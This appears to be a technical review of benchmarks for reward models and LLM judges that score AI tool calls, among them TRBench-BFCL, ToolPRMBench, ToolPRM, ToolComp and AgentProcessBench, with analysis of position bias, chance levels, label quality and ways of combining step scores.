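
### Results by split

The table gives four models' results from the first version (October 2025). Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate of the general LLM judges. Skywork-Reward, with 8 billion parameters, and InternLM2-Reward, with 7 billion, are scalar models trained for general use. The Qwen team built ToolRM, its best judge, on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which has 4 billion parameters. The percentages and the total imply the number of pairs in each split.

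| Split | Pairs | Claude Sonnet 4 | Skywork-Reward | InternLM2-Reward | ToolRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one tool, one call | 137 | 81.0 | 83.2 | 80.3 | 83.2 |
| several tools, one call | 71 | 77.5 | 70.4 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| one tool, several calls | 301 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| several tools, several calls | 390 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 92.6 |
| user-submitted: one tool, one call | 212 | 62.7 | 59.9 | 63.7 | 71.2 |
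| user-submitted: several tools, one call | 1,283 | 54.9 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| user-submitted: one tool, several calls | 34 | 82.4 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 94.1 |
| user-submitted: several tools, several calls | 60 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 88.3 |
| multi-turn | 495 | 41.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 | 52.1 |
| **average of the nine splits** | | 73.9 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 79.8 |
| **share of all pairs** | 2,983 | 64.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 71.9 |

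All four models do well on requests that need several calls, perhaps because missing or extra calls are easier to detect than a wrong value in a single call. Accuracy drops on the user-submitted requests, especially those that need a single call with several tools to choose from.

That split contains 43% of all the pairs, which explains much of the difference between the last two rows. The average of the splits weights each split equally, so one pair in the smallest counts as much as 38 pairs in the largest. Claude Sonnet 4 finishes slightly ahead of Skywork-Reward on this average but six points behind it on the share of all pairs judged correctly. Both measures are valid, so anyone claiming that one model beats another needs to state which measure they used.

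The judges in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how well the leading models of 2026 would do.

The benchmark scores scalar reward models and general LLM judges by different rules, so the gap between their multi-turn results may not show which kind is better at choosing the right call. InternLM2-Reward, a small scalar model, scored 61.2% on the multi-turn split. The general LLM judges scored between 34.5% and 41.2%, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest among them.

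### Position bias and chance levels

An LLM judge's choice can depend on the order of the outputs, which is known as position bias. IBM randomises the order, so favouring the first output helps a judge about as often as it hurts. TRBench-BFCL shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts the pair as correct only if the judge is right both times.

A scalar model scores each output separately, so swapping their order doesn't change the scores, and the model has to choose correctly only once. The table shows how different kinds of judge would perform under each rule.

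| Behaviour of the judge | Random order, one attempt | Must be right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| always recognises the correct call | 100% | 100% |
| guesses afresh each time | 50% | 25% |
| always picks the first output | 50% | 0% |
| has no ability, but picks the same output in both orders | 50% | 50% |
| recognises 40% of correct calls and guesses on the rest | 70% | 55% |
| recognises 40% and picks the first output on the rest | 70% | 40% |

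A scalar model with no ability behaves like the fourth row and scores 50%. An LLM judge with no ability can score anywhere from 0% to 50%, and scores 25% if it makes a new random guess each time. The judges' multi-turn results of 34% to 41% are therefore above the 25% expected from random guessing, but below the 50% that a scalar model would score by guessing.

The strict rule is useful because a developer can't rely on a verdict that changes when two outputs swap places. A scalar model is also convenient because it gives the same ranking every time. But if a model is only guessing, making the same guess every time doesn't make it more likely to pick the right call.

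A simple assumption puts the scores on one scale. Suppose that a model recognises the correct output in a share k of the pairs and guesses on the rest. A scalar model's expected score s and an LLM judge's expected score j are then

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad j = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

Solving the second equation for k and putting the result into the first gives

$$s = \frac{2j+1}{3}$$

For o3, j is 0.412 and k is 0.216, which corresponds to 60.8% on the scalar scale. InternLM2-Reward scores 61.2%, so its lead shrinks from 20 points to 0.4. With 495 pairs, the margin of error is about four points either way, so a 0.4-point difference is too small to be meaningful.

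o3 chose the right output in both orders on 41.2% of pairs, so its accuracy on a single attempt is between 41.2% and 70.6%. It would be 41.2% if o3 chose the wrong output in both orders on every pair it failed, which could happen if the wrong outputs were consistently more persuasive or if many labels were wrong. It would be (1 + 0.412)/2 = 70.6% if o3's failures all came from changing its choice when the order changed, because it would then be right in one of the two orders on each failed pair.

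| Model, on multi-turn pairs | Reported score | Single attempt: same wrong choice in both orders | Single attempt: random guesses | Single attempt: choice depends on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 34.5% | 34.5% | 56.4% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.0% | 41.0% | 60.7% | 70.5% |
| o3 | 41.2% | 41.2% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 47.5% | 47.5% | 65.0% | 73.7% |
| Qwen team's ToolRM | 52.1% | 52.1% | 68.1% | 76.1% |
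| InternLM2-Reward (scalar) | 61.2% | 61.2% | 61.2% | 61.2% |

The reported scores therefore don't establish that scalar models are better at judging multi-turn calls. InternLM2-Reward could be the best or the worst model in this table, although it ranks above Qwen3-235B-Thinking if InternLM2-Reward's errors are random guesses. In that case, InternLM2-Reward recognises only 22% of the correct outputs and guesses on the rest.

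Even its 11 points above chance may not all come from judging whether the calls are right. The correct outputs all come from BFCL's references, and the rejected ones all come from language models. If the two tend to differ in length or style, a reward model could gain a few points from that difference alone. The same problem could affect the single-turn pairs in both benchmarks.

Li and colleagues suggest that scalar models may carry over to tool calls better than judges that haven't had special training. That could still be right, but because of the scoring rule, their comparison of two models doesn't support it. Skywork-Reward, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored 70.2% over all pairs, while Skywork-Critic, a judge with 70 billion that the same company trained on similar data, scored 60.3% under the strict rule. If Skywork-Critic guesses when it can't tell which call is right,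 its score corresponds to 73.5% on the scalar scale, which would put it ahead of Skywork-Reward.

The unequal rule also disadvantages the Qwen team's own judge, ToolRM, which leads InternLM2-Reward by only 0.7 points over all pairs, or 21 pairs out of 2,983. If we assume random guesses, ToolRM's 71.9% would correspond to about 81%, and its lead would be about ten points.

### What training improved

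Training raised the overall scores of all four of the team's judges, by 7.2 to 14.3 points in the first version. On the multi-turn split, their scores rose from between 33.5% and 39.8% to between 49.9% and 52.7%. A matching formula labelled the training pairs, while BFCL marks multi-turn tasks by their effects. Li and colleagues therefore see the improvement as evidence that the judges learned to analyse calls instead of just learning the formula.

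Another possible explanation is that training made the judges more consistent without making them much better at recognising errors. The training set put the better response first in about half of the pairs, so a judge that favoured one position would often lose its reward. A judge with no ability to recognise errors would score 25% if it guessed separately for each order, and 50% if it picked the same output in both orders. All four trained judges ended up close to 50% on the multi-turn pairs.

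They could have improved in both ways, and scores under the strict rule can't separate the two. A simple fix would be to give half a point when a judge is right in only one order. Random guessing and always picking the first output would then both score 50%, as with scalar models. Benchmarks could also report the share of pairs on which the judge changed its choice, so that developers could still see how consistent it was.

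The scalar models in the later version provide another check because they have no position bias. Any improvement over an untrained or general scalar model therefore can't come from greater consistency between orders.

### The same models on both benchmarks

Skywork-Reward, Skywork-Critic and DeepSeek-V3 were tested on both benchmarks, although the Qwen team specified the March 2025 release of DeepSeek-V3. On IBM's benchmark, all three scored below a 7-billion-parameter ToolRM from IBM. On TRBench-BFCL, they correctly judged 70.2%, 60.3% and 61.5% of all pairs, respectively, and scored below the Qwen team's best ToolRM. Both benchmarks thus favour models that the benchmark's own developers trained on tool calls, but the size of the advantage can't be compared between them.

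The change in scoring alone would lower the results for Skywork-Critic and DeepSeek-V3. A judge that recognised 60% of the correct calls and guessed on the rest would score 80% on IBM's test and 70% under TRBench-BFCL's rule, even if both used the same pairs. A stronger position bias would widen the gap, to as much as 20 points if the judge always picked the first output when it couldn't tell which was correct.

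The scoring rule can't explain any difference for Skywork-Reward, because a scalar model faces the same rule on both tests. Any change in its accuracy has to come from the pairs. The split results show how much the choice of tasks matters:

| Group of pairs in TRBench-BFCL | Pairs | Skywork-Reward | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| single-turn, prepared by BFCL's developers | 899 | 89.2% | 88.7% |
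| single-turn, submitted by users | 1,589 | 62.7% | 57.6% |
| multi-turn | 495 | 59.8% | 41.0% |

Skywork-Reward's accuracy falls by 26 points from the first single-turn group to the second, although the rejected calls in both come from the same set of strong models. It falls by only three more points on the multi-turn pairs. This shows that pairs aren't always hard when strong models made the errors, and that single-turn tasks aren't always easy. Skywork-Reward would look reliable on a benchmark that took most of its tasks from the first group, but only moderately better than chance on one that took most from the second.

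User-submitted requests may be harder to judge because they are less tidy than those developers write for a test. They may also have more than one reasonable answer. If 30% of the pairs in a split contained two valid calls, a scalar model that was right on all the others would score 85%, and a judge that was right on all the others but guessed on the ambiguous pairs would score 77.5%. Experts would have to recheck a sample of these pairs to find out how much of the drop comes from the reward models and how much from the answers.

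## Can a reward model choose the right next step in a task?

The multi-turn pairs in TRBench-BFCL contain calls but not their results. A reward model that guides an assistant through a task normally has the results too, because it scores each new step after the earlier calls have run. The results provide more evidence, but they also give the model more information to process. A well-formed call that fits the request can still fail because of the state earlier steps left.

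Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPRMBench*, describe an example from BFCL's simulated file system. A user asks an assistant to find the files with "test" in their names, and the assistant finds them. The user then wants the images and text files copied into a folder called backup_tests. In simplified form, the reward model has to choose between these two steps:

```
history:    find(files with "test" in the name)  →  a list of paths
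rejected:   cp(source=<path to file>, destination=<path to backup_tests>)
chosen:     cd(folder=<folder that holds the files>)
```

The cp tool copies files and cd changes the current folder. In this file system, cp only works on items in the current folder, so the assistant has to change folder first. The chosen call is therefore cd, even though it copies nothing and the rejected cp call looks like progress. On most real computers cp accepts full paths, so a judge that relies on general knowledge may well pick the wrong step. To pick the right one, the judge has to read the tool's description and work out the current folder from the history.

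The chance of failure also grows with each step in a task. If an assistant gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete about 60% of ten-step tasks. A process reward model could prevent a mistake by flagging the wrong step before the assistant takes it.

### How ToolPRMBench builds its pairs

Li, Yao and colleagues released ToolPRMBench in January 2026. Each test case is a single decision in a task. The history before step t is

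$$h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where x is the user's instruction, each a is an action by the assistant and each o is the result. The reward model receives this history, the tool descriptions and two possible next actions, and has to pick the correct one. Most actions are tool calls, but some are messages to the user.

The tasks come from BFCL and three other tests of tool-using assistants: ToolSandbox, GTA and ToolTalk. The team collected wrong actions in two ways.

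In offline sampling, a language model receives the correct history up to some step and proposes the next action. A program compares the proposal's tool name and main arguments with those of the reference action. If they differ, the proposal becomes the rejected action and the reference action the chosen one. The proposal never runs, so each pair contains one isolated mistake.

In online sampling, a language model attempts the whole task, and the team keeps only the runs that fail. Another language model finds the first wrong step and writes a correction. The wrong step becomes the rejected action, the correction becomes the chosen action, and the steps before the wrong one become the history. The team used this method for interactive benchmarks such as BFCL and ToolSandbox.

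| Source of the tasks | All pairs | Test pairs | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 429 | 130 | 299 |
| BFCL | 354 | 111 | 243 |
| GTA | 118 | 118 | none |
| ToolTalk | 86 | 86 | none |
| **total** | 987 | 445 | 542 |

The paper's text gives the total as 984, three fewer than this breakdown.

Online sampling produces more realistic mistakes, but its labels depend on a language model's diagnosis. The team acknowledges that the reference used in offline sampling may not be the only valid way to complete the task.

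Both methods end the history before the first known mistake, so ToolPRMBench tests whether a reward model can spot an assistant's first wrong step, but not whether it can choose a good step to recover from it. For example, an assistant that has booked the wrong flight may need to cancel it before doing anything else. The benchmark includes such cases only where the labelling model missed an earlier error.

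To remove bad labels, the team asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 whether the chosen action was strictly better than the rejected one. The team kept a pair if all three votes were yes and removed it if all three were no. People checked some of the pairs on which the models disagreed. The team also compared 100 randomly selected results with human judgements and found 96% agreement.

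### Results for 17 models

The 17 models include general language models used as judges, process reward models for mathematics or web browsing, and three models that the team trained for this purpose. All three start from Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. ToolPRM-Base learned to name the better action directly. ToolPRM-CoT learned to write a short explanation first, from examples by GPT-5-mini. ToolPRM-GRPO was trained further with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that the Qwen team used for its judges.

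The table shows ten of the models. The last column leaves out the BFCL pairs.

| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average | Average without BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 72.3 |
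| Qwen3-4B | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 65.3 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 53.6 | 57.1 |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 | 76.0 |

The three commercial judges do well on GTA and ToolTalk, with scores from 82.5% to 93.0%. Process reward models made for other subjects do little better than guessing. Math-Shepherd, which scores steps in mathematical solutions, averages 50.9%, and the other three average between 49.2% and 52.8%.

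Larger models judge better overall. Qwen3's average score rises from 43.9% with 1.7 billion parameters to 63.0% with 14 billion. But the larger models have no advantage on the BFCL pairs, where the four Qwen3 models score 36.7%, 30.1%, 35.2% and 35.2%, from smallest to largest.

### Why strong judges fall below chance on BFCL

On the BFCL pairs, 14 of the 17 models score below 50%, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of these low scores could be due to chance. The scores appear to come from the 111 test pairs, since Claude's 45.9% equals 51 out of 111 but doesn't match any whole number out of 354. With 111 pairs, a model that only guessed would usually score between 41% and 59%, and all three commercial models are within or at the edge of that range. The Qwen3 models score well below it, so they either preferred the rejected action or often failed to answer in the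 required format.

Even a chance-level score is odd for GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because both helped to verify the labels. As judges, GPT-5 disagreed with the label on 62 of the 111 pairs and Claude on 60. If they had voted the same way as verifiers, both would have voted against at least 11 of the pairs, which could have stayed in only if a person overruled them. At most 49 pairs could have received three yes votes. Either people kept a large part of the BFCL set despite votes against it, or the models gave different answers in the two roles.

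The answers may differ partly because the questions did. The verifiers had to confirm that a particular action was better, while the judges had to choose between two unlabelled actions. A model may approve a plausible correction that it wouldn't have chosen on its own.

Another possibility is that the verifiers had more information than the judges. According to the appendix, the language model that diagnosed the failed BFCL runs received BFCL's reference answer, the error message and the results of running the calls. The judges received only the tool descriptions, the history and the two actions. According to the paper, the verifiers judged each pair "given the history", with no mention of the reference answer. If the verifiers received it, their agreement would show that the chosen action matched the reference, but not that a judge could have known this from the history.

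Wrong labels probably aren't the whole explanation. By the earlier formula for measured accuracy, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% would score 44% only if about 57% of the labels were wrong. About 36% of all the pairs come from BFCL, so a random sample of 100 should contain about 36 BFCL pairs. Even if all four disagreements in the human check involved BFCL, the error rate would be about 11%. For wrong labels to explain the whole score, the people checking would have to have missed most of the errors, which could happen if they also knew which action the label favoured.

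The copying example suggests that the judges may share a preference for actions that directly do what the user asked. If many BFCL pairs contain one such action and one step that has to come first, judges with this preference would regularly pick the wrong one, and a larger model wouldn't necessarily do better. One published example isn't enough to show how common these pairs are.

It's also unclear how much harm the rejected copying step does. If cp returns an error, the assistant can change folder and try again, and the run could still pass because BFCL's state check doesn't penalise extra calls. So the first wrong step in a failed run isn't always the one that made it fail.

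BFCL's services are simulated, so researchers could test the labels. They could run each action in a pair from the same state, let several strong models continue the task, and count how often the task succeeds after each action. If the success rates were equal, the pair would be a poor test of a reward model's judgement.

### How much the winner's training helped

ToolPRM-GRPO has the highest average, 78.6%, but 243 of its 542 training pairs came from BFCL and the other 299 from ToolSandbox. The team put all pairs from the same instruction in either training or testing, so no instruction appears in both. The test pairs still involve the same kinds of tools as the training pairs, and the same process labeled both.

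ToolPRM-GRPO's lead depends entirely on the BFCL pairs. Without them, it averages 76.0%, while the three commercial judges average between 84.0% and 84.8%. ToolPRM-GRPO was also trained on ToolSandbox data, but it scores 70.0% there, the same as Claude Haiku 4.5 and below GPT-5's 83.7%.

On BFCL, ToolPRM-GRPO could have learned a rule, such as the need to change folder before copying, that would be useful to a developer who wants a reward model for one particular set of tools. It could also have learned to recognise how the labelling model writes corrections, since that model wrote the chosen actions and other models produced the rejected ones. ToolPRM-Base and ToolPRM-CoT trained on pairs from the same sources but reached only 47.7% and 57.7%, so any such clue in the wording isn't easy to learn.

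GTA and ToolTalk are a better test of general ability because the main training set contains none of their pairs. ToolPRM-GRPO averages 79.0% on these two, against 64.9% for the untrained Qwen3-4B. The paper reports this 14-percentage-point gain as a 21.8% improvement, which is relative to the untrained model's score. ToolPRM-GRPO slightly outperforms Qwen3-14B, which is more than three times its size and averages 77.4%. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 score higher than all of these, at 84.9%, 88.4% and 92.3%.

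Training only to imitate examples lowered scores on the same two parts, from Qwen3-4B's 64.9% to 51.6% for ToolPRM-Base and 56.0% for ToolPRM-CoT. What the small model learned through reinforcement learning therefore partly carried over to new tools, while imitation seems to have made the other two models more dependent on their training data.

The team also tried to make training data more cheaply by having a language model insert a mistake into a correct run. This helped on GTA but made little difference on ToolTalk, where ToolPRM-Base became slightly worse. The inserted mistakes may not resemble the ones assistants make.

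ToolPRM-GRPO costs much less to run than the commercial judges, so it may still be the better choice when an assistant has to score many possible steps. In a small best-of-8 test, models with higher ToolPRMBench scores also tended to select better outputs. Li, Yao and colleagues released the code and data, so other groups can check the BFCL labels.

### Scoring a call as the model writes it

A reward model can also intervene before a call is complete. *ToolPRM* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a process reward model that scores each decision within a call. This model is unrelated to the three ToolPRM models in ToolPRMBench.

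This model gives separate labels to the function name, each argument, the full set of arguments, the finished call and the whole response. Candidate C in the weather example, which asks for New York's temperature in Fahrenheit, would get these labels:

| Decision | San Francisco | New York |
|---|---|---|
| function name | right | right |
| location | right | right |
| units | right | wrong |
| all arguments | right | wrong |
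| finished call | right | wrong |

The whole response would also be labeled wrong. A model that scores only finished responses learns from that label alone, but this one also learns where the error occurred.

Lin and colleagues took requests from two public collections, one of which includes requests that no available tool can serve. Two language models, Hammer2.1-3B and Hammer2.1-7B, wrote the calls, and a program labelled each decision by checking whether it exactly matched the accepted answers. In part of the data, they replaced function and parameter names with random strings so that the reward model had to rely on the descriptions rather than memorised names. The training set has about 5.1 million labelled decisions.

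The reward model is a version of Hammer2.1-3B that predicts a plus or minus sign after each decision. Its score is the probability of a plus:

$$s = \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + e^{s_-}}$$

Here s₊ and s₋ are the model's raw scores for the two signs. The formula works like the Bradley-Terry one, with the two signs in place of two outputs.

These scores guide a procedure called beam search:

1. The language model proposes M possible ways to continue each partial call.
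2. The reward model scores all of the continuations.
3. The program keeps the N highest-scoring ones and discards the rest.
4. The process repeats with the next decision until the response is complete.

For example, with N = 2 and M = 4, the reward model compares eight continuations at each decision after the first. It could discard get_forecast or "fahrenheit" as soon as the language model writes it. Best-of-n would finish all the candidates before scoring any.

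Lin and colleagues recommend a large M and a small N, a principle they call "explore more but retain less". They argue that a language model can't correct a function name it has already written, so keeping a wrong partial call wastes the rest of the search. In tests on ToolAlpaca, a set of simulated tools, raising M with N fixed at 4 generally improved the results. Raising N with M fixed at 4 helped less and sometimes made the results worse.

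To find out whether the detailed labels help, the team trained three reward models on the same data. All three had to judge whether the complete response was right:

| Labels used in training | Accuracy on complete responses |
|---|---|
| whole response only | 98.39% |
| all labels except individual arguments | 99.06% |
| all labels | 99.38% |

On the test set of 66,049 responses, the detailed labels reduced wrong verdicts from about 1,060 to 410. These accuracy percentages are far higher than those on the other benchmarks, but this test is easier. About 79% of its responses are correct, so a model that approved everything would score 79%. The test responses also come from the same collections as the training data and are labelled by the same program. If that program rejects a valid call because the call omits a default value, a reward model that also rejects it is scored as correct.

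The search results are a more useful test, because they show whether the scores lead to better calls. The table gives average scores on four single-turn categories of BFCL:

| Method | Hammer2.1-1.5B | Hammer2.1-3B | Hammer2.1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 82.79 | 86.86 | 88.65 |
| beam search without a reward model | 79.58 | 82.50 | 85.52 |
| majority vote | 83.38 | 86.13 | 88.27 |
| best-of-n with whole-response scores | 83.94 | 86.02 | 87.40 |
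| beam search with ToolPRM | 85.61 | 88.88 | 89.52 |

ToolPRM gives the best average for all three models, with gains of 2.8, 2.0 and 0.9 points over no search, and the smallest model benefits most. Best-of-n makes the two larger models worse, even though the reward model it uses was right on 98.39% of the responses in its own test. Lin and colleagues suggest that random sampling introduces small errors that ruin a call. A perfect reward model would still pick a correct candidate if there was one, so either the reward model also makes mistakes on BFCL that its own test didn't reveal, or too few of the sampled candidates were right.

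The pattern on ToolAlpaca is similar but less consistent. ToolPRM raised the smallest model's average from 69.30 to 72.93, but the 3B and 7B models gained only 0.4 and 0.6 points. For the 7B model, best-of-n scored 73.30, almost the same as ToolPRM's 73.36. On API-Bank, a third benchmark, the 1.5B model gained 1.1 points when it had to call a known tool and 1.7 when it had to choose one from a list.

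Lin and colleagues also tested whether a language model could correct its own calls afterwards. Qwen2.5-32B improved from 87.21 to 88.04 on BFCL after reviewing its output. They describe this as a minor gain and note that Hammer2.1-7B with ToolPRM scores higher. But Hammer2.1-7B already scored higher without ToolPRM, and adding ToolPRM improved its score by 0.87 points, almost the same as Qwen's 0.83. The comparison therefore doesn't show that stopping errors early works better than reviewing a finished call.

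Lin and colleagues presented the work at the ACL conference in July 2026. Their method applies to errors within a call, where the request and the schema usually contain the evidence needed to judge an argument. It doesn't address the copying problem, in which every part of the call can look right even though the assistant should have made a different call first.

### Scoring the steps or the whole run

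A process reward model produces many scores for each run, so a developer who wants to pick the best of several runs has to combine them. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with an outcome reward model.

ToolComp has 485 tasks that require several tools, such as web search, a calculator, weather records, stock prices and Python. The calls depend on each other, which Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Enterprise)* defines as using the output of one tool to decide the input of the next. About 85% of the tasks need at least three tool calls, and about 20% need seven or more.

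People worked through each task alongside a language model. The model proposed a plan and then wrote each step as a thought, a choice of tool and the input for that tool. When a person marked something as wrong, they rewrote it, and the model continued from the corrected version. This produced 1,731 step labels and, for each correction, a pair containing the model's step and the person's rewrite. Because people corrected mistakes as they occurred, one task could provide several pairs without earlier mistakes carrying over into later steps.

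Nath and colleagues first used the pairs to test 16 language models as judges. Each judge compared the steps in both orders and got half a point if it declared a tie or changed its choice when the order changed. Guessing therefore scores 50%, which avoids the problem with TRBench-BFCL's stricter rule. The best judge, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 80.2%, and the average was 67.5%. The judges date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but a fair way to score position bias already existed before the later benchmarks.

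For the main comparison, the researchers built both reward models from Llama-3.1-8B and trained them on tasks and labels generated by language models. GPT-4o took the place of the human corrector. A language model then made 50 attempts at each ToolComp task. The researchers repeatedly drew 30 of the 50, kept the attempt with the highest reward-model score and checked its final answer.

When the original Llama-3.1-8B made the attempts, the process model selected correctly 42.65% of the time, compared with 23.89% for the outcome model. When a version of Llama trained on tool use made them, the process model selected correctly 60.25% of the time, about 11 points ahead of the outcome model. The process model also led with 10%, 25% and 50% of the training data.

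This is evidence in favour of scoring steps, but the size of the lead depends on two design choices. One is how much each label covers:

| Each label covers | With tool results | Without tool results |
|---|---|---|
| a whole step | 60.25% | 55.43% |
| one part of a step | 49.48% | 45.70% |

Including the tool results helped, as expected if the right step depends on what earlier calls returned. But more detailed labels made selection worse, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found. Label quality may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues could check each argument against a known answer, while GPT-4o had to judge whether a thought or a search query was reasonable. Nath and colleagues suggest that such detailed labels may be noisy and restrict what the model learns. Lin and colleagues also kept the labels for the complete call and response.

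The other choice is how to combine the scores. The table applies four rules to two invented runs. Run P starts badly but recovers, with step scores of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.95. Run Q looks reasonable throughout, with scores of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70, but ends with a wrong answer. The last column gives the real results on ToolComp.

| Rule | Run P | Run Q | Selected run | Accuracy on ToolComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
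| highest score | 0.95 | 0.80 | P | 60.25% |
| lowest score | 0.20 | 0.70 | Q | 23.68% |
| average | 0.58 | 0.77 | Q | 25.74% |
| product | 0.11 | 0.45 | Q | 23.06% |

The process model would score far below the outcome model's roughly 49% if its step scores were combined by any rule other than taking the highest. Taking the lowest score or the average penalises runs that recover from an error. Multiplying the scores favours short runs, because each extra number below 1 makes the result smaller. Six steps that score 0.9 each give 0.53, while two that score 0.8 each give 0.64.

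Nath and colleagues tested these options on ToolComp itself and then compared the best combination with the outcome model, so the reported lead may be somewhat too large. They also found that the highest score tends to come late in a run. By then, the model's input includes most of the tool results and perhaps the answer, so that score may work much like an outcome score. The advantage could come partly from judging the end of the run well rather than from tracking every step.

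Taking the highest score suits ToolComp because its tools mostly look things up or calculate, and a bad search does little harm if the assistant then tries a better one. The same rule would be risky for an assistant that issues refunds. If it refunded the wrong order and then the right one, a high score for the second refund could hide the mistake. Taking the lowest score would expose the wrong refund, but it would also reject runs with a harmless failed search. A developer would need to know which mistakes the assistant can undo, and labels that only mark steps as right or wrong don't show this.

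## Can a reward model find the error in a finished run?

In ToolPRMBench, the reward model chooses between two actions, one of which is labeled "wrong". A developer reviewing a finished run has no alternative action to compare with each step, and the run may contain any number of errors, including none.

A step can also be neither right nor wrong. If an assistant opens a valid web page and the server returns an error, the step achieved nothing, but it was worth trying. A benchmark that allows only "right" and "wrong" has to either reward or punish that step.

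Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a third label for such cases in *AgentProcessBench*, which they released in March and presented at the KDD conference in August. The benchmark has 1,000 runs, and people labelled all 8,509 of the assistants' steps. Each assistant message counts as one step, whether it calls a tool or answers the user.

### Three labels and a rule for later steps

| Label | Meaning | Examples |
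|---|---|---|
| +1 | correct, and moves the task forward | calls the right tool, reads a result correctly, corrects an earlier mistake |
| 0 | reasonable, but with little or unclear effect | meets an outside failure, restates a plan |
| −1 | wrong or harmful | misreads a result, breaks a policy, repeats a failed call without changing it |

After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the assistant corrects the mistake or moves to a part of the task that doesn't depend on it. If an assistant refunds the wrong order and then sends a polite, accurate email about that refund, the email gets −1 too. This rule saves annotators from arguing about whether a step can be right when its premise is wrong. But one mistake can produce many −1 labels, so their number doesn't show how many separate mistakes a run contains.

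The 200 tasks come in equal parts from four benchmarks: BFCL, τ²-bench, HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles) and GAIA (research questions that need web searches and files). Five language models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted each task.

The labels show that a run's outcome is weak evidence of whether any single step was correct. In failed BFCL runs, 64.3% of the steps were correct, while 14.0% of the steps in successful HotpotQA runs were wrong.

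### How far people agreed

Two experts labelled each run independently and settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, they agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most steps are correct and two people who often answer "+1" will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Fan and colleagues report 0.767, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 53% of the steps.

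The annotators started with the official solution and labels from three language models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People tend to drift towards suggestions they see, an effect called anchoring. To measure it, the team had a separate group label 100 of the runs without the models' suggestions. Their labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of the steps.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and introduced little systematic bias. This is plausible, since the final labels matched the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of the steps. But two annotators who read the same suggestions could also agree more often because they followed the same wrong ones, and the recheck can't rule this out. Any such bias would favour DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, which the team also tested as judges. Neither came first, so this bias doesn't explain which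 judge ranked highest.

### Two ways to score a judge

The benchmark gives a judge the task, the tool descriptions and the whole run, and asks for a label for every step. The prompt tells it to use only what the assistant could have known at the time, although the judge can see how the run ended. Fan and colleagues then compute two scores:

$$\text{step accuracy} = \frac{\text{steps with the same label as the human one}}{\text{all steps}}$$

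$$\text{first-error accuracy} = \frac{\text{runs with the same first } {-1} \text{ as in the human labels}}{\text{all runs}}$$

If neither the judge's labels nor the human labels contain a −1, the run counts as correct for first-error accuracy. Step accuracy pools the steps of all runs, so a run of 20 steps counts ten times as much as a run of two steps.

An invented run shows how far the two scores can differ. A customer asks a shop's assistant to refund a lamp that arrived broken.

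| Step | What the assistant does | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds two orders, a lamp and a kettle | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | tries to load a photo of the damage, but the server times out | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | refunds the kettle | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | emails the customer that the refund is complete | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 5 | closes the case | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | notices the mistake, reverses the refund and refunds the lamp | +1 | +1 | +1 |

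Judge A matches five of the six labels, for a step accuracy of 83%. But it places the first error at the email instead of the refund, so its first-error accuracy on this run is 0. Judge B matches only three labels, for a step accuracy of 50%, but it finds the first error. A developer trying to fix the assistant would learn more from judge B.

First-error accuracy gives no credit for a near miss, so judge A scores no better than a judge that marks step 1 as the first error. It also doesn't measure anything after the first error, including whether the judge detected the recovery at step 6.

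### What the judges got right and wrong

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models or versions of models. The table shows nine of them, averaged over the four sources of tasks.

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
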